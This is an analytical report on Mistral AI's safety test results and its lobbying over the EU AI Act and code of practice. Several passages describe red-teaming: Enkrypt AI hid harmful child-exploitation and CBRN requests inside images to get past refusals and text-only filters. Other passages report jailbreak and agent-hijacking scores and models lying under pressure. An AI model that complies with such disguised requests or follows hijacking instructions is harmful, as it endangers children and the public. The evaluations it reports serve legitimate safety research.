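Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, including Röttger, measured how often models fail, which a list of chosen questions can't show. Their 2023 paper, *SimpleSafetyTests*, used 100 short English prompts, 20 in each of five areas. The prompts were undisguised requests that nearly any developer would want a model to refuse. The team tested 15 models, and three trained annotators judged each answer. All three agreed in 92% of cases.

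The Mistral 7B chat model gave unsafe answers to 49% of the prompts, ranging from 35% of those on child abuse to 65% of those on scams and fraud. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 1% of the prompts and Claude 2.1 to none. Openness alone doesn't explain the gap, because Meta's Llama 2 is also open and gave no unsafe answers. Three other open models did worse than Mistral's.

Vidgen and colleagues then repeated the test with the four-sentence safety prompt that Mistral had written for the model. Unsafe answers fell to 10 out of 100. Mistral had reported that the model declined all 175 unsafe requests in its own test with the same prompt. The difference is too large to put down to chance, so the outside team probably used harder requests or judged the answers more strictly.

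The study also covered two Zephyr chat models, which other developers had made from Mistral 7B. Without a safety prompt, one failed on 9% of the prompts and the other on 36%. People who download a model can therefore make it safer as well as more dangerous.

Mistral has improved a lot on this test. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, scored 0.91 out of 1 on the same prompts in results that the Future of Life Institute collected in May 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.93, and Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 0.81. AI models graded these answers, whereas people graded the ones in 2023, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. But the change of graders can't easily explain a rise from about half to about nine-tenths.

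### Requests hidden in images

The most alarming results came from the *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (May 2025) by Enkrypt AI, an American company that tests AI systems and sells products to protect them. The report covers two models, Pixtral-12B and the larger Pixtral-Large, which both accept images and text and answer in text.

The test had four steps:

1. Enkrypt wrote 500 prompts about child sexual exploitation, including grooming and blackmail, and 200 about CBRN weapons.
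2. It turned each prompt into a pair consisting of an image and a text, with the harmful instruction embedded in the image.
3. It sent the pairs to Pixtral-Large through Amazon's cloud service and to Pixtral-12B through Mistral's own platform.
4. Reviewers assessed the answers and calculated the attack success rate, which is the share of prompts that produced an unsafe answer.

On average, 68% of the prompts succeeded. For the CBRN prompts the figure was 90%.

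Putting a harmful request in an image can get it past two safeguards at once. A model trained to refuse harmful wording in text may not recognise the same request in a picture, and a filter that checks only text will miss it. The moderation service Mistral sold at the time classified text. Its later filter, Shieldstral, can also check images, so it could catch some of these requests for developers who install it.

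Enkrypt reached Pixtral-12B through Mistral's platform, so the result can't be blamed on a downloaded copy with its safeguards removed. But developers had to add Mistral's moderation service themselves, and Enkrypt's description of its method doesn't mention any such filter. The test therefore shows how the models behaved without one, and a company with good filtering might have got better results.

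The models produced text, not images. Enkrypt's reviewers defined failure broadly, counting suggestive language and not ending the exchange as well as open compliance, so the 68% probably includes both mild and very serious lapses. In the partly redacted examples Enkrypt published, both models complied with a request about grooming while adding that such conduct was illegal and that the information was for prevention. Enkrypt was right to count these responses as failures if they still contained usable advice.

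The CBRN figure is harder to interpret. The reviewers considered the quality and relevance of each answer, but Enkrypt does not report testing whether the instructions would work or whether an attacker could have done just as well with a search engine. A long, technical answer about a nerve agent can still be wrong. Only a controlled trial with human participants could establish whether the models provide real help. Enkrypt's result shows that the models rarely refused, which is necessary but not sufficient for helping an attacker.

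It is also unclear which subjects the 90% covers. Enkrypt's list of categories has chemistry, biology, radiology and nuclear science, but the passage that gives the result refers to chemistry, biology and cybersecurity.

The uncertainty about whether a model's output would really help someone cause harm matters less for child exploitation. Text that sexualises a child is harmful even if it teaches nobody anything, and advice on manipulating a child doesn't depend on technical details that a model might get wrong.

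### What does "60 times" mean?

Enkrypt AI (2025) compared Mistral's two Pixtral models with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It said in its press release that the Pixtral models were 60 times more prone to give text responses related to child sexual exploitation, the figure that news headlines used, and 18 to 40 times more likely to produce dangerous CBRN information.

A ratio like this depends heavily on the safer model. The numbers in this table are invented to show how:

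| Invented case | Unsafe answers, model A | Unsafe answers, model B | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 60 | 59 percentage points |
| Second | 60 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 30 | 58 percentage points |
| Third | 60 of 10,000 | 1 of 10,000 | 60 | 0.6 percentage points |

Between the first case and the second, model B gives one more bad answer and the ratio halves, although model A hasn't changed. In the third case the ratio is 60 again, but both models refuse almost everything. Nobody can tell from the ratio alone whether model A is dangerous or model B is just extremely cautious.

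The Pixtral models failed on 90% of the 200 CBRN prompts. Enkrypt gives two figures for how much less likely the rivals were to fail, 18 times in one part of its report and 40 times in another, without explaining the difference. The first implies that the rivals failed on 5% of the prompts, or 10 of them, and the second implies slightly more than 2%, or four or five. A difference of five or six answers would be enough to account for the gap.

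The Pixtral models cannot have failed on more than 100% of the child-exploitation prompts, so a ratio of 60 means that the rivals failed on at most 1.7%, or about 8 of 500. If the overall 68% is an average across all 700 prompts, the Pixtral models failed on about 59% of the child-exploitation prompts and the rivals on about 1%.

The figure of 60 is large partly because the other two models hardly ever failed, and it could easily have come out as 40 or 90. Whatever the exact ratio, Mistral's models gave unsafe answers to most of the prompts. Two rival models of the same generation refused nearly all of them, so a much lower failure rate was possible at the time.

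Enkrypt had a commercial interest in a striking result, since it recommends continuous red teaming, adaptive guardrails and monitoring, and sells that kind of thing. According to the press release, it tested several models that handle images but focused its report on two popular ones from Mistral, and it said that any such model could have these weaknesses. It also withheld nearly all of its prompts and the models' answers, which is responsible with this material but makes the test hard for outsiders to repeat. The exact percentages therefore deserve less trust than the general finding. It would be hard to produce that finding through slanted grading alone if the rival models really faced the same prompts and reviewers.

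### How Mistral and Thorn replied

Mistral did not dispute the numbers in its public reply. A spokesperson said the company "has a zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the report in detail, according to Davies in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*. The spokesperson called red teaming for this kind of material essential and said Mistral was "partnering with Thorn on the topic".

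Thorn, the non-profit with which Mistral had made its child-safety pledge, told Davies that it was not currently working with Mistral on any red teaming, though the two were in discussions. Mistral may have been thinking of the pledge when it spoke of a partnership, but most readers would have taken its statement to mean that Thorn was already helping to test the models.

### Disguised requests in 2026

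For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute also gathered scores from four larger sets of safety tests. Mistral Large 3 came last in all four, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Meta's model had no scores.

| Collection | Mistral Large 3 | Seven competitors |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | 0.67 | 0.80 to 0.98 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.40 | 0.77 to 0.94 |
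| TrustLLM | 0.50 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Center for AI Safety dashboard (lower is better) | 69.3 | 34.8 to 60.2 |

Stanford's HELM Safety averages five tests, including the set of 100 plain prompts on which Large 3 scored 0.91. Another of the five, HarmBench, measures resistance to jailbreaks. Large 3 scored only 0.47 on it, while the next lowest, DeepSeek, scored 0.68, and OpenAI and Alibaba reached 0.99. Mistral had evidently trained the model to recognise a dangerous request much better when it is stated openly than when the wording conceals it.

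Mistral's average of 0.67 is probably too low, however. Large 3 scored 0.14 on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. BBQ offers three answers to each question, so random guessing would score about 0.33. Large 3's much lower score suggests that it often answered in a format that the scoring program, which looks for exact matches, didn't accept. Google's model scored 0.00 on the same test, but its average excludes that result. Excluding BBQ for every company raises Mistral's average to about 0.81, ahead of Z.ai at 0.77 but behind the other six.

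A model can avoid needless refusals, such as the one Mistral's team had criticised in Llama 2, without being as easy to jailbreak as Large 3 was. *XSTest* (2023) introduced a test for such refusals, with 250 safe prompts that an overcautious model may refuse, and tried it on the first Mistral 7B chat model. HELM Safety includes XSTest, and Large 3 got a good score of 0.94 on it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models got the same score while resisting jailbreaks about twice as well.

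AIR-Bench is the most damaging of the four. It measures how many of 5,694 harmful requests a model properly refuses, across 314 narrow categories drawn from government rules and company policies. Large 3 did worst on the group that includes cybersecurity and operational misuse, where it scored 0.21 and no competitor scored below 0.70. The averages in this part of the index may be unreliable, because Google's is lower than all four of the group scores it should summarise. But Mistral is so far behind in every group that correcting the averages wouldn't change its position.

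Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests. The large apparent improvement on 0.21 is uncertain because the two figures come from different sets of requests, and because a developer's own result can look better than an outsider's, as it did with the 175 requests in 2023.

The other two collections cover a wider range of behaviour. TrustLLM includes truthfulness, fairness and privacy. Large 3 came second on truthfulness with 0.51, behind Anthropic's model at 0.52. Large 3's safety score of 0.50 was the lowest, but no competitor scored above 0.69.

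The dashboard of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, combines six tests, two of which bear most directly on catastrophic risk. The first uses expert-level questions about viruses that specialists think a model should refuse. Lower scores are better, and Mistral's Large 3 got the worst possible score of 100, which should mean that it refused none of them. This was typical of the industry on this subject. DeepSeek also scored 100, Google and Alibaba scored 99.5, and OpenAI scored 84. Only Anthropic and xAI, with scores in the low forties, had models that refused much.

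In the second test, testers try to misuse an AI agent directly or to hijack it with instructions hidden in material it reads. Large 3 scored 90.9, almost the same as the xAI and DeepSeek models, while the Anthropic and OpenAI models scored 44.5 and 41.5. These weaknesses matter more as customers give agents access to their files and accounts. Better containment, which Mensch recommends, would limit the damage from a hijacked agent even if the model remained easy to fool.

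Large 3 also did worst of the eight models on a test of whether pressure can make a model lie, scoring 58.6 against 9.9 for OpenAI's model. But in text-based adventure games, it did less wanton harm than Anthropic's or OpenAI's model.

All these scores describe behaviour in tests, but the Future of Life Institute also lists serious incidents involving each company's products. For OpenAI and Google, the list includes lawsuits that blame chatbots for users' deaths. The only entry for Mistral is about hackers who stole source code and training data from the company in 2026. This is mildly reassuring, but Mistral's chatbot has fewer users than ChatGPT, and Mistral might never find out if someone used a downloaded Mistral model to commit a crime.

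### Russian propaganda

Mensch had said that AI's real near-term danger was its influence on opinion, and in June 2026 Mistral did badly on a test of one form of that influence. According to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026), the Institute of the Estonian Language, which the Estonian government funds, built the test to measure whether models avoid taking positions on topics that Russia uses in its "strategic narratives".

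The institute put 75 questions to 60 models in English, Russian and Estonian. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, the questions covered 14 propaganda narratives in neutral, biased or manipulative wording. One narrative presents the removal of Ukrainian children from war zones as a legitimate evacuation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 graded each answer from 1, for repeating the Russian line, to 5, for a balanced response. Specialists at Propastop, an organisation that works on disinformation, checked the grading.

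All four Mistral models the institute tested scored below 40%. The most advanced one came 47th, behind some Chinese models, according to Trabucchi's *European AI and the propaganda test*. The highest score was 95.2, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that at least 12 of Mistral's answers referred to sanctioned sources such as Russia Today or Sputnik.

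The judge was an Anthropic model, and it may have ranked Anthropic's models highest partly because their answers resembled its own. This does not explain Mistral's result well, because models from Nvidia and Alibaba came right after Anthropic's. Some of the narratives also overlap with real historical disputes, such as what Western leaders promised Moscow about NATO when Germany reunified, so a low score on those questions may partly reflect a disputed opinion. The institute's *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, the leaderboard that includes this benchmark, comes with published data and descriptions of its methods, so outsiders can examine its scores more easily than Enkrypt's.

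Mistral replied that the institute had tested "raw" models, before customers had adapted and validated them, and that its work assistant Vibe Work has filters to block questionable sources. This is a fair point about what Vibe Work's customers see, but Trabucchi objects that many users, including public bodies, reach the models in other ways. The filters would also have helped less than Mistral implies, because the models had no web search during the test and answered from what they had learned in training, which blocking websites doesn't change.

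Arvi Tavast, the institute's director, concluded that commercial models seem more robust than open ones, though he had expected better from Mistral. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 is an exception, an open model that finished near the top. Trabucchi points out that many government and security organisations can't send confidential data to a commercial cloud, so they choose open models that they can run themselves. That is more worrying for Mistral's business, because it courts these customers. France signed an agreement in 2026 to use Mistral's technology in its armed forces.

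Another test used Mistral's finished chatbot, Le Chat, so the reply about raw models doesn't apply. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, found in April 2026 that Le Chat repeated false claims about subjects including Russia, Iran and China in 50% of cases in English and 56.6% in French, Desmarais reports. An earlier NewsGuard figure for Mistral was about 37%, according to The Decoder. These percentages cover only false claims that NewsGuard chose for the test, so they don't measure how often Le Chat's ordinary answers are false.

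NewsGuard thinks the likely cause is the Pravda network, a group of 370 websites that appears to publish propaganda in bulk so that search engines and chatbots pick it up. Such material can reach a chatbot through its training data or through web search. The Estonian test excluded web search, and Mistral's models still did badly, so better search filters would probably fix only part of the problem.

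## Why did Mistral oppose EU rules for general-purpose AI and then sign the code?

Mistral responded to the Estonian propaganda test by saying that its customers adapt and check its models before using them. The company has reasoned this way since its first year. In 2023, while the EU was finishing its AI Act, Mistral argued that the law should regulate companies that build products with AI models, not the models themselves. It lost that argument, but the duties in the final text were light enough for Mensch to call them manageable. In July 2025 he signed a letter asking for a two-year pause, and about a week later Mistral became the first leading developer to say it would sign the EU code.

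### Regulating the use or the engine

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT appeared. In June 2023 the European Parliament decided to add obligations for developers of general-purpose models, then usually called foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, says Parliament did this because these models can behave in ways even their developers don't expect, and because a bias in the training data can reappear in whatever other companies build on them.

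Mensch objected publicly in October, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He called models "middleware", a tool for other programmers, and said that people who build applications should make sure their applications are safe. In a November statement quoted by Willison (2023), he said, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." He argued that although people can write malware in the programming language C, the law bans the malware and not the language. He saw language models as a more abstract way of programming computers, and thought nothing in their behaviour justified treating them differently.

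This works well for many everyday harms. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications while a games company uses the same model to write dialogue. The bank could seriously harm people, the games company probably couldn't, and the developer may not know about either. A rule about lending decisions puts the duty on the bank, which chose the risky use.

But the bank can only test the model it has received. If the model treats applicants with foreign names worse, the cause may lie in training data the bank has never seen. The Centre for Future Generations also warned in 2023 that a law confined to applications would mainly burden everyday uses and smaller businesses, while the few large companies that develop models would regulate themselves. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, argued that weak security in a model carries over into the products built on it, and that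 the Act should have required safeguards such as red teaming for every foundation model.

The comparison with C is weakest for catastrophic misuse. Someone writing malware in C has to know how to design it, whereas a language model can supply some of that knowledge. Models were poor at supplying it in 2023, which made Mensch's claim about their behaviour easier to defend. By 2026 he accepted that they could help attackers. A ban on malware still applies to a criminal who uses a downloaded model, but it helps the victims only if it deters the criminal or the police stop the attack in time.

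### Cédric O and the three governments

Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs. In the summer of 2023 the company opened an office in Brussels and put him in charge of its relations with the EU, Social Europe reports. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies said the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

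Mistral had unusual access to senior officials for a company with 22 employees. Just over two months after its founding, its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. President Emmanuel Macron invited the company to dinner at the Élysée Palace along with Dust, another French start-up. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that the week after he said something, the highest level of the state made an announcement based on it. O and Mensch both sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI, as did representatives of Meta and Google.

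As a minister in 2022, O had said "we need more regulation", even if that meant having different rules from the United States. In his defence, the Parliament added its rules for general-purpose models only later. But the 2023 letter's main argument was competitiveness, and a year earlier he had been willing to accept the disadvantage of different rules from the United States.

His financial interest also drew criticism from French senators. France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government and from owning shares in tech companies. Corporate Europe Observatory says his Mistral shares reportedly earned him €23 million. It does not explain how he could hold them despite the ban or cite any finding that he broke either restriction.

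The dispute deadlocked talks between the Parliament, the Commission and the member states on 10 November 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that France and Germany led the resistance and argued that the proposed rules would hurt companies like Mistral. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, who advised a German member of the Parliament, said that as he left the room he would have given the Act a 10% chance at most.

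Nine days later, Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) described a joint paper by the three governments, which wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would have to publish model cards describing each model's capabilities and limits, and a governance body could check them. There would be no sanctions at first, though the EU could introduce some later if companies broke the code. Fortune (2023) gave the example that the law would cover OpenAI's ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model that ran it.

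The paper placed the inherent risks "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", which is very close to Mensch's position. That is consistent with Mistral having persuaded the French government, but the German developer Aleph Alpha had made the same point in its own lobbying papers, and it met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November. Both governments also had an obvious interest in promoting a national champion. Corporate Europe Observatory claims that the two start-ups tipped the scales, but a record of meetings cannot prove that. IAPP's account does show that the governments used Mistral's prospects as an argument.

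### A compromise Mistral could live with

Negotiators reached a deal on 8–9 December 2023, after about 36 hours of talks. It lay between the two earlier positions:

| | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | A broad set, including checks on fundamental rights | Binding law |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Model cards under a code of conduct | No sanctions at first |
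| Final compromise, December 2023 | Transparency for all, stricter duties above 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Binding law |

Mistral lost the argument that the law should not regulate models at all. It did much better on the content of the rules, because the final Act left out most of the obligations the Parliament had proposed. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold for the stricter duties, so none of Mistral's models would then have faced them. Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", though he still opposed any duty to disclose business secrets.

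His campaign looked worse in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while lobbying for looser rules, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. Bourgeot adds in *Mistral AI in Microsoft's Orbit* that Mistral had campaigned as a champion of open source shortly before it turned to proprietary models.

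Mistral's talks with Microsoft overlapped with its lobbying, which is a fair reason to discount its claims of European independence at the time. The overlap doesn't show that Microsoft directed the lobbying, and Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules. But lawmakers weighing the case for a European challenger would have wanted to know it was in talks with a large American company.

### The pause letter and the signature

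By March 2025 Mensch sounded fairly relaxed about the Act. According to Bertuzzi (2025), he thought it had been premature and too focused on technology but was "in a workable state". He saw Europe's fragmented markets and its companies' lack of ambition in adopting AI as bigger problems.

Four months later he joined a campaign to delay it. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies formed around the Paris summit that February, published an open letter to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. ActuIA's *Stop the Clock* and DIGIT both name Mensch among the signatories. Events then moved quickly:

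- **3 July 2025.** Leaders of nearly 50 companies ask for a two-year pause of the duties for general-purpose models and high-risk uses, as Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports. The Commission turns them down within days.
- **10 July.** The Commission publishes the final code.
- **11 July.** OpenAI says it will sign. MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) calls it the second leading company to do so, after Mistral.
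- **1 August.** The Commission announces the first 26 signatories, including Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).
- **2 August.** The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.

The letter covered the rules that the code helps companies follow. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral Ask EU to Delay Start of AI Act Rules* (2025) says the companies asked to postpone the rules for the most powerful models, so Mistral can't explain signing the letter as a favour to customers who worried only about high-risk uses.

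Even so, Mistral could consistently ask for a delay and then sign the code. The companies that asked for the delay had complained of "unclear, overlapping" rules, and the code made some of them clearer. MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) notes that in June the Commission had said it was open to a pause if the compliance tools weren't ready in time. Publishing the code removed much of that reason for a pause for general-purpose models. After the Commission refused the delay, Mistral would have to comply from 2 August anyway and could choose only how to do so.

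### What Meta and xAI did

The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and Mistral signed all three. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Mistral without any restriction but notes that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list and had said beforehand that it would not sign.

Refusing to sign the code doesn't exempt a company from the Act. Meta has to show in some other way that it meets its legal obligations, and so does xAI on transparency and copyright.

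In early 2025, well before the final text, Meta called the code's second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Like Mistral, Meta released open-weight models at the time, so that practice doesn't explain why Mistral signed the code and Meta refused.

xAI made a stranger choice. The safety chapter matters only to developers of the most advanced models and deals with the largest risks, and yet this was the part xAI accepted. Its refusal of the other two suggests that disclosure and copyright bothered it more than risk management did. Mistral might have been expected to feel the same way, given how little it says about its training data, but it accepted both chapters.

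### Three explanations for signing

No detailed public explanation from Mistral has surfaced, so outsiders have to infer its reasons from its circumstances and its other statements.

Legal certainty is the best-supported explanation for why Mistral signed. The Commission says that companies which follow the code face a lower administrative burden and have more certainty than those that use other methods. A developer that refuses has to work out what counts as adequate documentation or copyright policy, then persuade the AI Office that it is right. Mistral had about three weeks to prepare. In its white paper *European AI: A playbook to own it*, which cites figures from December 2025, Mistral complains that legal uncertainty had complicated its contracts and customer relationships. Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, on applying the code consistently, so signing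 let Mistral follow how the office interprets the code and perhaps influence that interpretation.

Meta could also have signed the code but declined. Size could explain the difference, since Meta can afford the lawyers to build its own case that it complies with the rules, and Mistral had fewer people to spare for that work.

The commercial explanation is plausible but rests on circumstantial evidence. Mistral sells to European companies and governments, and in its white paper it asks the EU to favour European suppliers when buying technology in strategic sectors. It also proposes that EU institutions use European AI for their internal work, subject to strict criteria that include compliance. Mistral would have looked foolish asking for this while rejecting the EU's own code. However, signing can't have done much to set Mistral apart, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed too. The signature's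 value was probably defensive, because a public-sector buyer comparing Mistral with OpenAI might have held a refusal against Mistral.

Mensch may also have found the code tolerable. He had called the Act manageable in 2024 and workable in 2025, but both remarks were about the Act itself and came before the code was finished. Mistral was the first to sign, which suggests little reluctance. The safety chapter may have been easier to accept than the promise in Seoul, because Mistral could give its safety framework to the AI Office without publishing it.

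These explanations are compatible. Mistral must have found the code at least tolerable, since it could have refused to sign, as Meta did. The deadline made a ready-made way to comply attractive, and Mistral's dependence on European customers may explain why it committed to the code before any of its larger rivals.

### What Mistral has asked for since

In 2023, Mistral argued that the law should leave models alone, but in the white paper it takes for granted that the EU will regulate them. On general-purpose AI, it asks the EU to clarify the documentation requirements, finish the technical standards sooner and define the thresholds for systemic risk, without proposing a figure. It also wants developers of general-purpose models to have access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test a system under a regulator's supervision.

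Mistral wants the biggest change in copyright law. It proposes a levy on the revenue of every commercial provider that offers AI models in Europe, including foreign ones, to finance a fund for new creative work. In return, providers would be shielded from liability for training on material accessible on the web. Mistral had signed the copyright chapter, but it evidently regards the law behind that chapter as a handicap. PulseAugur's *Mistral AI CEO slams US rivals' 'fear marketing' on AI regulation* says Mensch pointed out that his American rivals were calling for regulation after making extensive use of the world's data themselves.

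In 2026 the EU reopened the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The hardest argument was about industrial products that other EU laws already cover. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted to relax the rules for these products and that Siemens wanted an end to "double regulation". Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator, warned that moving all these products to sector-specific laws would split the Act into twelve separate compliance systems. The package took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

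The companies behind the 2025 letter therefore got a delay for high-risk uses after all, but by then the duties for general-purpose models had applied for almost a year. Mistral does not appear to have commented publicly on the package. In its white paper, Mistral asks the EU to remove overlaps between the AI Act and other digital laws, and to exempt companies from a requirement if they already meet an equivalent one elsewhere. These changes are close to what Siemens wanted and would help Mistral's industrial customers at least as much as Mistral.

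Mistral has said even less about enforcement. The white paper doesn't discuss how the AI Office should investigate developers or when it should fine them, but it does propose that no new rule should apply until the standards and guidelines explaining it are available. This is reasonable from the point of view of a company that saw the final code 23 days before the duties began, since nobody can prepare properly for a requirement that is still being written. But companies take part in the discussions that produce these documents, and Corporate Europe Observatory accuses the largest ones of using that access to weaken the code. Under Mistral's proposal, a developer that disliked a rule could also delay it by dragging out work on the guidelines.

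## What does the EU code require of Mistral, and how is it enforced?

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for Mistral. The lower tier applies to every general-purpose model on the EU market and mostly concerns documentation. The upper tier addresses catastrophic harm and applies only to models with systemic risk. Mistral signed the parts of the code for both tiers, but the upper tier's duties bind it only if one of its models belongs in that tier, and outsiders can't tell for certain whether one does.

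### What every developer owes

Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) sets out both tiers of obligations. Every developer has to keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on its model what the model can and can't do, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. If a model carries systemic risk, its developer also has to test it (including with red teaming), reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattacks.

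The code's transparency and copyright chapters help companies meet the lower tier's requirements, and its safety and security chapter helps them meet the upper tier's. Mistral's signature doesn't prove that it has an upper-tier model, because the European Commission also lists the Italian telecoms company Fastweb and the French software company Linagora as signatories of the whole code.

Developers of open-source models can skip some of the documentation the Act requires, but they still need a copyright policy and a public training summary. They lose the exemption if the model carries systemic risk, Arab 48 reports. Mistral's Large 4 might not qualify in any case. The Act reserves the exemption for licences that freely allow use, modification and distribution, and Large 4's licence requires a separate agreement from anyone who wants to sell access to it as a service. Large 3 is more likely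 to qualify, since the European Open Source AI Index lists it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

### Is Large 4 above the threshold?

Under the Act, a model belongs in the upper tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Seoul commitments use almost the same wording, and Mistral could again argue that its models trail the leaders. But the Act also presumes that a model qualifies once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model has to persuade the Commission that it doesn't belong in the upper tier. The Commission can also assign a model trained with less compute to that tier.

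A common estimate of training compute is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per active parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four. Parameters that are inactive for a token aren't used in these calculations, so they don't count.

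The preview of Large 4 had 49 billion active parameters, so it would exceed the 10^25 threshold if Mistral trained it on more than about 34 trillion tokens (10^25 divided by 6 × 49 billion). The same calculation works for the final version and for Large 3, which has 41 billion active parameters according to NVIDIA.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 41 billion | about 41 trillion |
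| Mistral Large 4, preview | 49 billion | about 34 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4, final version | 52 billion | about 32 trillion |

By this method, whether the preview crosses the threshold depends on its number of training tokens, which Mistral does not appear to have published. Developers of other large open models have reported using from about 15 trillion to more than 30 trillion. The preview would have used about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP if trained on 20 trillion tokens, well under the threshold, and about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP if trained on 40 trillion, which is over it.

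The hardware offers another way to estimate the compute. Mistral said it built the model on 4,000 Nvidia chips over two months, according to The Straits Times' *France’s Mistral unveils ‘Le Chonk’, its latest model in sovereign AI push*. Using the more exact figure of 3,800 chips, two months of continuous work comes to about 20 billion chip-seconds, so each chip would have to average about 500 trillion operations a second to reach 10^25 FLOP. That is roughly a fifth of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at the 16-bit precision often used for training, and well-run training jobs commonly exceed that share.

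This estimate suggests that Large 4 is above the threshold, but it assumes that Mistral kept all the chips busy with this one model. Repairs, smaller experiments and less efficient phases of training would all lower the total. But the Act also counts computation used to improve a model after its main training. According to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, Mistral was still running reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, when it opened the preview. Large 4 is therefore probably near or above the threshold, but a reliable answer would need Mistral's own records.

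The Act instructs the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which could settle the question, but the Commission's pages about the code and its enforcement don't name any models. Mistral's legal site calls Large 3 a "General Purpose AI Model" without mentioning systemic risk, which suggests that Mistral puts it in the lower tier. Companies have to notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, so the AI Office should know more than the public does.

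### From the framework to the decision to release

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns the upper tier's duties into ten commitments. Bengio, whose warnings about autonomous agents Mensch disputes, chaired one of the working groups that drafted it. If Large 4 is in the upper tier, Mistral has promised to follow these commitments from development onwards.

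The developer first writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk, called tiers, and describes the safeguards each tier requires. The framework also includes an estimate of when the developer's models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far, and it assigns responsibility for managing the risks. The developer has to approve the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, then review it at least once a year, or sooner if there is reason to think it no longer works.

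Next, the developer identifies the risks. Every signatory with a model in the upper tier has to assess four:

- **CBRN.** The model could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or more harmful.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for example against critical infrastructure.
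- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Mensch's point about unplugging AI addresses only part of the definition of loss of control. An operator who can still cut the power may no longer be able to direct an agent reliably. Signing the code commits Mistral to assessing this risk, though not to the view that it is likely.

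The chapter also includes two of Mensch's own concerns. Harmful manipulation covers much of his worry about AI's influence on opinion. The chapter gives less weight to concentration of power, which he called the main risk in October 2026, listing it as one of several examples that developers should consider when they look for further systemic risks.

The developer then analyses each risk by gathering outside evidence, testing the model, working out how the harm could occur, and estimating its probability and severity. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate" instead of a number. The tests must meet the state of the art and include open-ended exploration, since a fixed list of questions can miss unexpected abilities.

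The developer must also give independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. Publishing the weights can count as giving access. The developer must not take legal action against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service. Mistral's terms of service forbid probing its products for weaknesses, so Mistral would have to make an exception for these evaluators.

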